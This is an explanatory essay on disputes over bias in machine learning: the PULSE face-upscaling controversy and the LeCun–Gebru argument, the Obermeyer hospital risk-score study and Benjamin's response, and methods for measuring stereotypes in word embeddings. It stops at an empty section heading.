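PULSE is a program that turns a small, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. In June 2020 it turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man, and two machine-learning researchers, Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru, argued in public about what this meant. Nobody knew at first what had caused the result, so part of the argument was about something an experiment could settle. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, the parties agreed on most of the numbers.

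### How PULSE works

A blurred picture has lost information that nobody can recover. If someone shrinks a photograph from 1,024 pixels a side to 16, each remaining pixel stands for 4,096 of the originals, and a vast number of different faces would shrink to the same 256 pixels. Earlier methods learned to minimise the average difference from the original photograph, which pushed them towards a smooth blend of all the possible faces. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) instead aimed for a single sharp face, requiring only that it look real and shrink to the given picture.

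To make the faces look real, they used StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip company Nvidia that turns a list of 512 random numbers into a picture of a person who does not exist. Nvidia had trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr. PULSE itself does no training. It starts from random numbers, generates a face with StyleGAN, shrinks the face and measures how much it differs from the blurred input. Then it adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference and tries again, for a total of 100 rounds in about five seconds. It keeps the numbers close to the kind StyleGAN was trained on, because other numbers tend to give distorted faces or no face at all.

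This procedure does not take into account who is in the photograph. If a white man's face in dim light shrinks to the same pixels as Obama's, it is a correct answer by PULSE's standard.

### What LeCun and Gebru said

On 19 June a programmer, Denis Malimonov, released an online demonstration that let anyone try PULSE, and the next day a Twitter user posted the Obama picture. Vice reported that Robert Ness, a research engineer, ran the code on his own computer and found the same problem. PULSE also turned blurred pictures of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the actress Lucy Liu into pictures of white women. In the online magazine The Gradient (2020), Andrey Kurenkov collected most of the posts that followed.

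After a professor wrote that the Obama picture showed the dangers of bias in AI, LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said PULSE made everyone look white because the training photographs mainly showed white people. If someone trained exactly the same system on photographs from Senegal, he wrote, "everyone will look African". Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote, and urged him to listen to scholars such as the sociologist Ruha Benjamin.

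The argument ran three questions together, and the two of them were mostly answering different ones.

| Question | LeCun | Gebru |
|---|---|---|
| Why did PULSE turn Obama white? | The training photographs | Offered no rival explanation |
| What causes harm from machine learning in general? | Several things, but in current systems mainly data | Social and structural problems as well as data |
| What do researchers owe to the people affected? | Care, but engineers who release products need to take more | Attention to how society uses their work, and to what those affected tell them |

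Kurenkov points out that LeCun's first sentence can mean either that only biased data makes a system biased or that data was the main problem in this case. LeCun said the next day that he meant the narrower claim and would otherwise have written "only when". The grammar supports his reading, but he was replying to a remark about AI in general, and his first sentence was general too. Gebru also had reason to expect the broader claim. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), she had complained in a conference tutorial that many people's understanding stopped at the need for more diverse datasets.

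The dispute was more than a misunderstanding, because LeCun also made a general claim the same day. He wrote that older systems relied on features that people designed by hand, whereas modern ones learn their features from raw data, which "leaves us with data as the primary source of bias". He listed other sources too, including the model's architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it, but he thought data was usually the main one. Several machine-learning researchers disagreed. Maxim Raginsky replied that what a system learns depends on the interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss function, and that people forgot this whenever the subject was bias.

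Some of this dispute was about the meaning of "bias". Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, brought up inductive bias, the assumptions that allow a learning algorithm to generalise beyond its examples, and LeCun answered that he was talking about something else. People would still disagree about how much the data contributes to the result even if nobody used the word.

Gebru's claim was about harm, which doesn't require biased data, so she could be right even if LeCun was right about the Obama picture. She had said in her tutorial that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", according to a VentureBeat column critical of LeCun. *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter prompted by the exchange, gives the example of a hypothetical lender with unbiased data that could still use an accurate model to find the borrowers who will put up with the worst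 terms.

Gebru criticized LeCun as a fellow machine-learning researcher, not as a social scientist. She had written her doctorate at Stanford under Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, and described herself as trying to educate "people in our own community". Most of the people who challenged LeCun on technical grounds also built models for a living.

The argument soon turned to tone. LeCun ended a thread of 17 posts by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion, and Gebru answered that she had better things to do. His critics objected that he had lectured an expert on her own subject and told a Black woman to control her feelings, during worldwide protests against racism. His defenders thought people had misread a technical remark and then attacked him for explaining it. LeCun said he had written the thread for everyone following the discussion. On 25 June he told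 Gebru that he admired her work and was sorry his way of communicating had become the story. She replied that it had done so because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". He left Twitter three days later, asking people to stop attacking her and his other critics.

### Was it the data or the search?

The artist Mario Klingemann produced the first evidence against LeCun's explanation. He used the same StyleGAN model on the same blurred picture of Obama, started the search from different random points, and got more varied faces, several of them not white. In *Import AI 202*, Clark quotes Klingemann's conclusion that StyleGAN was "perfectly capable of producing diverse faces" and that PULSE's algorithm failed to capture them, but warns that his set-up was not identical to PULSE. Klingemann himself told The Verge, in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)*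 (2020), that nobody can judge an algorithm from a few samples.

Menon and colleagues at first said that the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data, though there might be other factors. They then added an analysis to their paper, in which they varied the region of StyleGAN that PULSE searches and found no apparent difference. They also compared PULSE's success rates across groups in a more balanced set of photographs. PULSE found a face that shrank correctly for 79 per cent of Black people and 83 per cent of white people, a gap they thought too small to explain what they had seen. They also tried many random starting points, as Klingemann had, and reported that this "did not seem to have an effect". That conflicts with his result, and it is hard to tell why because neither side published counts of the faces it obtained.

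They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, citing a study by Salminen and others in which 73 per cent of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10 per cent were Black. This is good evidence that StyleGAN was skewed. But StyleGAN could still produce Black faces, so the figures don't explain why a search guided by a picture of a Black man would end at a white face.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explained how a search can make an imbalance worse. Suppose that 80 per cent of animals are dogs and 20 per cent are cats, and that a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a particular blurred picture. The probability that the picture shows a dog is still (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that always chooses the more likely animal will draw a dog every time it is given such a picture. Jalal and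 colleagues instead proposed posterior sampling, which picks at random from all the images that could have produced the blurred one, in proportion to their probability. It would draw a dog two thirds of the time and a cat one third.

They tested this by training three versions of StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor, on different mixtures of cats and dogs. They then gave PULSE and posterior sampling the same generators and the same pictures, shrunk to 8 pixels a side, and counted the animals that each method reconstructed as the wrong species.

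| Training pictures | Method | Cats that became dogs | Dogs that became cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 50% cats | PULSE | 160 of 500 | 179 of 500 |
| 50% cats | Posterior sampling | 119 of 500 | 146 of 500 |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

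The tests on cats and dogs support LeCun's prediction about Senegal. When cats were the majority in the training pictures, PULSE turned nearly every dog into a cat, and when the pictures were balanced, its errors were roughly balanced too. But his thought experiment changed only the data, so it could not have shown what the algorithm contributed. Jalal and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the algorithm. With 20 per cent cats in the data, this reduced the share of cats that became dogs from 81 to 56 per cent. In these tests, the data determined which animal PULSE got wrong more often, and its search method increased those errors. Data alone therefore does not explain PULSE's errors on cats and dogs, and probably does not explain its errors on faces either. The evidence on faces is weaker because Jalal and colleagues used a different generator for each method there.

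A better algorithm doesn't remove the problem either. Posterior sampling still got 56 per cent of the cats wrong and only 12 per cent of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues proved that this kind of gap is unavoidable when one group is a majority and the blur can hide who belongs to it. If there are 80 dogs and 20 cats, a method that keeps those totals must turn as many dogs into cats as cats into dogs. Ten errors of each kind would affect one in eight dogs but half the cats. As with COMPAS, someone has to choose between two standards, here getting the overall mixture right and giving each group the same chance of being shown correctly. Jalal and colleagues chose the first, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention.

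LeCun had suggested equalising how often each category appears in training. The researcher Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this was "also an algorithmic choice". Deciding what the categories are is a more serious difficulty than deciding whether the fix counts as data or algorithm. Jalal and colleagues showed that no method can be equally accurate for white and Asian people and also equally accurate for white, South Asian and East Asian people, unless blurred South Asian and East Asian faces can always be told apart. They took their concern about racial categories from Hanna and other critics of how computer scientists treat race, so in this case, at least, modellers understood a social critique well enough to write a theorem about it. They responded to the critique by looking for a standard that works without naming any groups.

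*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) examined face generators. One co-author, Devin Guillory, had sharply criticised LeCun in 2020. In a sample of 1,000 FFHQ photographs, annotators judged 69 per cent of the people to be white and 4 per cent Black, and a generator trained on FFHQ reproduced roughly the same mixture. The researchers then applied truncation, a common technique that makes generated faces look better by pulling them towards the average face. At a strong setting, the share of Black faces fell from 4 per cent to zero. When the generator had been trained mostly on Black faces, truncation increased their share. Menon and colleagues do not describe using truncation, so this result does not directly explain the Obama picture, but Jalal and colleagues found the same pattern with cats and dogs.

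### Newer image generators

Many later image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept a trained model fixed and changed only the settings of this process, such as how much fresh noise to add at each step. Changing the settings alone could make the images more or less biased than the training data.

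They also warn against using the word "amplification" loosely. Researchers who compare a model's pictures of surgeons with real surgeons can't tell whether the model exaggerated its training data or copied it. Even a comparison with the training data can mislead. Roos and colleagues describe a study by Seshadri and others of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The model had learned from detailed captions, but testers had given it short, gender-neutral prompts. Once Seshadri and others allowed for that mismatch, much, but not all, of the apparent amplification disappeared.

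Bias can also come from the text that reaches the generator. Some newer systems first pass the user's prompt through a language model, along with standing instructions called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) found that these systems' pictures were more demographically skewed than those of other systems, although they matched the prompts better. Removing the system prompt greatly reduced the share of demographically loaded words in the processed text. So the text can describe an engineer as a man before the system generates a picture, and a more balanced set of training photographs would not necessarily correct that.

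These findings count against LeCun's general claim more than against his claim about PULSE. Researchers have also become more careful with the word "bias". *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, separates representation bias, an uneven mixture in the output, from amplification bias, a shift away from the mixture in the training data. In its example of amplification, women made up 25 per cent of the training set but only about 10 per cent of the output for the prompt "engineer". The survey uses "bias" for measured differences only. That avoids one confusion but leaves open what the mixture should be, such as whether a generator should show male and female engineers in the proportions found in the profession, in the proportions found in photographs, or in equal numbers.

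### What researchers owe

Early in the exchange, someone asked LeCun whether researchers should choose their data more carefully. He answered that engineers needed to do so more than researchers did, because bias does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. That comparison is hard to dispute, but many researchers took his answer as an excuse. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that research sets norms for what engineers later release, and that someone who ran an industrial laboratory should know this. LeCun replied that he had never denied it. Michael Rovatsos, a computer scientist, compared the case to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, a problem that was not left to refrigerator makers to solve.

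Fabian Offert thought the trouble began with the choice to work on faces. In *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, he argued that sharpening unrecognisable faces has no legitimate use outside films and games, and that police would use such a tool whatever disclaimers came with it. Menon and colleagues had presented faces as a test case for a general method with possible uses in medicine and astronomy. Offert replied that faces were a convenient and impressive test case but not a necessary one.

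People usually defended the PULSE team by saying that researchers have to work with the data they have. They need standard datasets to compare a new method with older ones, and collecting new data is expensive. On this view, researchers should state their data's limits in the paper, and whoever builds a product from the work should deal with them. That is a fair answer to people who want every laboratory to gather its own balanced photographs, but not to Offert, who wanted researchers to use fewer faces. His case depends on a prediction about the police, which he supported mainly by pointing to COMPAS. Several people at the time took a position between these two that is easier to act on. They wanted researchers to test the system on different groups and publish the results.

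Menon and colleagues tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, the accepted benchmark for the task, a set of celebrity photographs that was almost 90 per cent white. Damian told The Register that a more varied test set would have revealed the problem (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020). Within days of the controversy, the team ran such a test and added a model card, a short statement of a model's uses and limits in a format Gebru had helped devise. The card describes the face version of PULSE as "purely" an art project.

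But more varied photographs alone would not have been enough. The team measured success by whether PULSE found a face that matched the input picture when shrunk, so a result could count as a success even if it turned a Black man white. Menon and colleagues acknowledged that the measure was lacking. Menon, who is Indian, got a more informative result when he ran PULSE on a photograph of himself: "a lot of the times it would make me white."

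## The hospital risk score: one finding, two accounts of the remedy

In the argument over PULSE, Gebru urged LeCun to listen to scholars such as Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton. Eight months earlier, in October 2019, Benjamin had commented in the journal *Science* on a study of a hospital risk score. She accepted the study's finding but objected to how the researchers explained it. Since nobody disputed the numbers, the exchange helps show what else people disagree about.

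Researchers in medicine, health policy and economics wrote the study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). One of them, the economist Mullainathan, had helped to prove that risk scores can't meet several fairness conditions at once.

### What the score was for

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who should have them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to estimate, developers try to predict need instead, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

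The software in the study uses a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, treatments and costs, but not race. The score is its prediction of the patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

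Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the score's inputs and outputs, which outsiders rarely get. Their sample covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All were insured under contracts in which the hospital bore some of the financial risk of their care.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers counted the active chronic conditions of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

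When they compared costs instead, the disparity almost disappeared. At the median score, the next year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The score was calibrated for costs but not for illness because spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients also had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

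Suppose Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, have the same four chronic conditions. Carol lives near the hospital and sees two specialists, and her care costs $9,000 a year. Denise works shifts and lives two bus rides away. She misses appointments, nobody refers her to a specialist, and her care costs $7,200. The software correctly predicts that each woman's care will cost the same next year as it did this year. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, Carol gets a nurse and Denise doesn't.

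Denise's care costs $1,800 per condition, so she would need a fifth condition to get the same score as Carol. The researchers found roughly this gap at the 97th percentile, where Black patients had one more condition than white patients. Yet anyone who checked the predictions against the bills would find no mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

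COMPAS has a similar problem, because an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. The hospital could compare the score with records of illness, but courts have no better record than arrests of who committed crimes.

### Changing the label

A model's label is the quantity it learns to predict. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data, excluding race, to train three new models that differed only in their labels. One label was "avoidable costs", which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

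| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models found patients who were both expensive and sick, and a developer could have defended using any of the three. But predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

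The study's best-known result is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who automatically qualify from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation uses race, and it never adds sick white patients whom the score also missed. The 46.5 per cent therefore reflects the size of the disparity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly presents it as the effect of changing the label, for which the 26.7 per cent in the table is a better guide.

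The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

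Predicting cost made some sense. One aim of these programmes is to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. A hospital that switches to predicting chronic conditions will select patients who account for a smaller share of its spending, 12.1 per cent instead of 16.5. A hospital that bears the financial risk might prefer to predict cost for that reason, even if it understood the study. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes don't reduce costs overall, and that they work mainly by preventing medical crises.

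### Benjamin's commentary

In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, Benjamin describes the study accurately and praises the researchers for measuring health more carefully than the developers had. She disagrees with the researchers about causes. She asks readers to imagine that Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, arrives at Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 and staff assess her with a tool that predicts costs. Because hospitals have spent little on Black patients, the tool underestimates her needs. The hospital sends her home, and she dies of cancer. The real Lacks was admitted to a segregated ward and also died. Benjamin argues that a tool that does not use race can still continue the effects of segregation, because it is trained on records that segregation shaped.

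Benjamin also objects to the researchers' language. Black patients do not "cost less", she writes, "so much as they are valued less". Obermeyer and colleagues had concluded that "something about the interactions of Black patients with the health care system" reduces their use of care. Benjamin says the cause is "structural and interpersonal racism". The researchers mention Black patients' lack of trust in medicine, but she blames medicine for not being trustworthy.

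This makes the two texts sound further apart than they are. The researchers make their remark about interactions after listing possible causes, including discrimination and doctors' beliefs about Black patients' intelligence and tolerance of pain. They also state plainly in their abstract that "we spend less money caring for Black patients". Benjamin acknowledges that they mention some of the context, but finds the wording passive and sanitised.

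### Whether they disagree about the cause

Much of the disagreement about causes goes away if we apply Chalmers's test and drop the word "racism". Obermeyer and colleagues describe two main ways spending could come to differ. Poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and Black patients may receive different treatment because of their race. Benjamin's "structural racism" plausibly covers both, since it would include the reasons poverty is more common among Black families.

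Neither text shows how much of the gap in spending would persist between Black and white patients with the same income. The study cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor and found that those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Because the assignment was random, differences in patients' income can't easily explain that result. But the trial doesn't show how much of the $1,801 gap comes from interactions between doctors and patients.

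The two descriptions of the cause do not divide social scientists from machine-learning researchers either. Mullainathan and Benjamin are both social scientists. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who develop methods for fairer models, described the case much as Benjamin did. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), they attributed the lower spending to "systemic racism" and warned that an algorithmic solution can sometimes hide the need for deeper change.

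### Which remedy to pursue first

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, published six weeks after the study, Mullainathan (2019) compared the study with an earlier experiment in which he and Marianne Bertrand had sent fictitious CVs to employers. Applicants with typically white names got 50 per cent more calls for interview. He wrote that fixing this bias had proved extremely difficult because it meant changing people's minds. For the hospital score, he and his colleagues already had a prototype solution. They had offered health systems free help replacing their scores, and many had accepted.

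He also wrote that in the hospital case "the culprit was a computer program". That description fits his own study poorly, and Benjamin had warned against descriptions of this sort. The program predicted costs accurately, but spending was already unequal, and the choice of cost as the label turned that inequality into unequal access to nurses.

Still, neither rejects the other's remedy. Mullainathan says in the same column that better algorithms won't resolve "deep, structural bias". Benjamin has said that technologies can be improved but aren't the ultimate solution to structural racism, according to CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers*. They differ mainly in emphasis. Mullainathan wants people to make the repair because it is easy, and Benjamin worries that attention to the algorithm will overshadow the discrimination behind it. She is predicting how institutions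 will behave, and neither text offers evidence for or against her prediction. The repair reused the company's existing system, so it probably didn't take much money or effort away from larger reforms.

Benjamin also suggests that if institutions valued Black people more, the tool "might work similarly for all". Equal spending on equally sick patients would remove the racial disparity, but it wouldn't make cost a good measure of need. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential originals. A model trained on costs overestimated women's number of chronic conditions relative to men's by 0.73, while a model trained on conditions showed no such gap. Hospitals would therefore have a reason to change the label even if they treated Black and white patients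 equally.

### What the repair leaves in place

A new label changes who qualifies for the programme, but not the gap in what the hospital spends on equally sick patients outside it. It could even make that gap harder to notice, because once the score no longer depends on costs, its auditors will have less reason to look at spending.

Qualifying for the programme also doesn't guarantee a place. About 3 per cent of patients scored above the automatic cut-off, but enrolled patients made up only 1.3 per cent of the sample. Nakagomi (2026), in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, points out that enrolment depends on whether staff can reach patients, have their trust and share a language with them. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose patients at random among those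 with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

Health records can be biased too. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, despite being sicker. If Denise rarely sees a doctor, her fourth condition may be undiagnosed, and a model trained on diagnoses would then treat her as healthier than Carol. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that diagnoses can reflect doctors' judgement and patients' circumstances as well as disease. This problem is smaller than the one with costs, but changing the label again may not solve it, because someone has to examine Denise before her condition can be recorded.

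The study measured who would qualify for extra nursing, but not whether it would make them healthier. The sickest patients may not be the ones it helps most, and none of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit.

### What a hospital can do about structural causes

Benjamin ends her commentary by calling for tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk, instead of only assessing individuals. She doesn't set out a plan for hospitals, but her proposal partly answers the objection that structural explanations give them nothing to do. Obermeyer and colleagues had already collected much of the data such a tool would need. They found that Black patients received less specialist care and more dialysis than equally sick white patients, which is evidence about the hospital as well as the score.

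A hospital could make the same comparison for each of its clinics every year. If one clinic refers fewer Black patients with early kidney disease to specialists, the hospital can change its referral rules. If patients miss appointments because they can't get there, it can pay for transport or open in the evening. The trial of Black and white doctors suggests that recruitment matters too. A hospital can't raise wages across a city or end housing segregation, so part of the structural remedy is up to governments. The rest is no vaguer than a new label, although it will probably cost more and take longer.

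*Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026) combines the two kinds of change. Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and states use these algorithms to identify adults who are medically frail. The existing versions miss most adults with functional disabilities, and the gaps are worse for Black, Native American and rural enrollees. The proposed redesign would count more diagnoses, use more sources of data and stop requiring a doctor to certify that someone is frail. That requirement is an institutional rule, so changing the algorithm's label would not remove it. The redesign identified more people in every group and narrowed racial disparities, but gaps between rural and urban enrollees remained.

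### Later research on labels

Modenesi and colleagues also found large errors hidden by an accurate average. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35, close to the 1.36 observed. But for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the records, the prediction was 0.78 too low on average. It was too high for healthier patients, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

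Black patients were more likely to be in the group whose illness the score underestimated, which accounts for some of the racial disparity. Even within that group, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients. Modenesi and colleagues also trained one model on costs and another on chronic conditions. The overall gap between Black and white patients was about 0.60 conditions with the first model and 0.13 with the second. This reduction agrees with the original study, though both results ultimately come from the same hospital.

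Finding a bad label has become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method, AEquity, that used 1,024 records, 3 per cent of the data available, to identify which of three labels would produce the least bias. But somebody still had to propose the three labels and have records for each. As Modenesi and colleagues note, an audit can't detect bias in the outcome it uses as its standard.

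### The rules that followed

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the case as an example of a system that was lawful but wrong, and argues that the system broke no regulator's rule. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that bans health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, explains that these include tools for assessing health or determining eligibility, which would probably cover a care-management score.

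Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This duty fits the 2019 case poorly, because the racial disparity came from the label and the software didn't use race. A hospital would still have had to identify the software because it used age and sex. The duty might not cover a score based only on past costs, although the general ban would still apply. DLA Piper (2024), another law firm, noted that the rule did not directly address implicit bias.

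In June 2026 the department announced that a federal court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*.

Nakagomi argues that the impact assessments required in the European Union and Canada can also miss later problems, because they mostly examine systems before or at launch. Checks at that stage missed problems in Amsterdam, where a repaired welfare-fraud model failed in use. A hospital score can also get worse if its developer retrains it on new claims, because patients it leaves out may receive less care and cost less, which makes their low scores look correct. Nakagomi wants hospitals to regularly compare each group's enrolment with its medical needs, and to reassess the score whenever the developer updates it.

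## Tests for stereotypes in language models: what the scores measure

A language model estimates how likely words are in a given context, and it learns to do this from huge amounts of human writing, some of it prejudiced. The researchers who audited the hospital risk score could compare it with blood tests, but no comparable check exists for whether a model has learned stereotypes. Researchers have therefore had to invent ways to measure stereotyping, and since 2016 they have argued about whether those measures work. The critics took their main tools from psychology and political science, and some machine-learning researchers now use the same tools.

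### Removing gender from word embeddings

The argument began with word embeddings, which many language programs relied on before today's models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often several hundred, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. If we treat each list as a position in space, words with similar uses are close together, and the steps between words also carry meaning. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

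In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan looked in word embeddings for associations that psychologists had found in people. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2017. The psychologists had used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are much quicker when they pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than the other way round.

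Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used distance in place of reaction time. For each flower and insect, they compared its closeness to a set of pleasant words with its closeness to a set of unpleasant ones. The flowers and insects were 1.50 standard deviations apart on this scale, where the largest possible gap is 2. Typically white American names were closer to the pleasant words than typically Black American names were, with a gap of 1.41. The names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious CVs gave a similar result.

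Psychologists report figures of about the same size for people, but the two sets aren't comparable because the human figures depend on how much people vary, while the embedding test can only measure how much the words vary.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also made an argument one might expect from a sociologist. They wrote that bias in machine learning means prior information, which anything intelligent needs, while prejudice is bias that does harm. Identifying the harmful biases requires knowledge of a society, they argued, so no algorithm can remove prejudice by itself.

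A month earlier, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) had published a method for removing gender stereotypes from an embedding, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* An embedding trained on Google News had completed the analogy in the title. The researchers took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and found the direction in the embedding space that best captured the difference within the pairs. They measured a word's gender bias by how far it pointed along that direction. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they set this component to zero. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" was equally close to both.

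To check the result, they generated 150 analogies between "she" and "he" and showed them to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The crowdworkers judged 19 per cent of the analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6 per cent afterwards. The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that this method left much of the gender bias in place. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embedding, half of them male and half female, and had a program sort them into two clusters by position alone. The clusters matched the original bias of 99.9 per cent of the words before debiasing and 92.5 per cent after it, compared with about 50 per cent for a random split. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words, which predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with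 98 per cent accuracy before debiasing and 89 per cent after.

The method failed in this way because it moves other words relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes how far those words are from one another. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Apart from their use of the word "bias", the two papers disagree less than the title *Lipstick on a Pig* suggests. Gonen and Goldberg accepted that the earlier method was a "perfect solution" for removing the gender direction from neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described associations between neutral words, which they called indirect bias. They had noticed that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and calculated that gender accounted for about two thirds of its similarity to "softball". But they had used only a few examples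 to judge how well their method reduced indirect bias. The papers still differed on how much of the association survived, and Gonen and Goldberg answered that question by experiment, without needing social scientists to explain the problem to them.

### Scores without a stated harm

Gonen and Goldberg worried that a CV-screening program could learn to favour men from the associations that debiasing leaves behind, but they did not test such a program. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They compared the harm that each paper gave as its motive with the harm that its method measured or reduced, and often found a similar gap between the two.

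| Subject | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers whose method addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of allocation | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other harms of representation | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with language linked to a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

A paper can count in more than one row. The largest mismatch is in the first row, where 30 papers said that people might lose jobs or other opportunities, but only four had a method that addressed such a loss. A typical paper might warn that employers would reject women, and then measure only an embedding. About a third of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for their work, and these often treated bias as a performance problem.

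Researchers also used "racial bias" for different things. Some meant that an embedding placed African-American names closer to unpleasant words. Others meant that programs for detecting offensive language rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. An embedding can reflect prejudice in what people write about a group, whereas these programs penalise members of the group for how they write.

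Blodgett and colleagues make the modest request that researchers state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also ask researchers to treat demeaning portrayals as harmful in themselves. This would make many of the papers easier to defend, because a paper on stereotypes would no longer need a hypothetical case, such as an employer using the model, to show harm. Their third recommendation is much more demanding. They want researchers to work with the communities their systems affect and "reimagine the power relations" between those communities and technologists. The papers would become clearer even if machine-learning researchers accepted only the first two recommendations.

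### How a benchmark turns probabilities into a score

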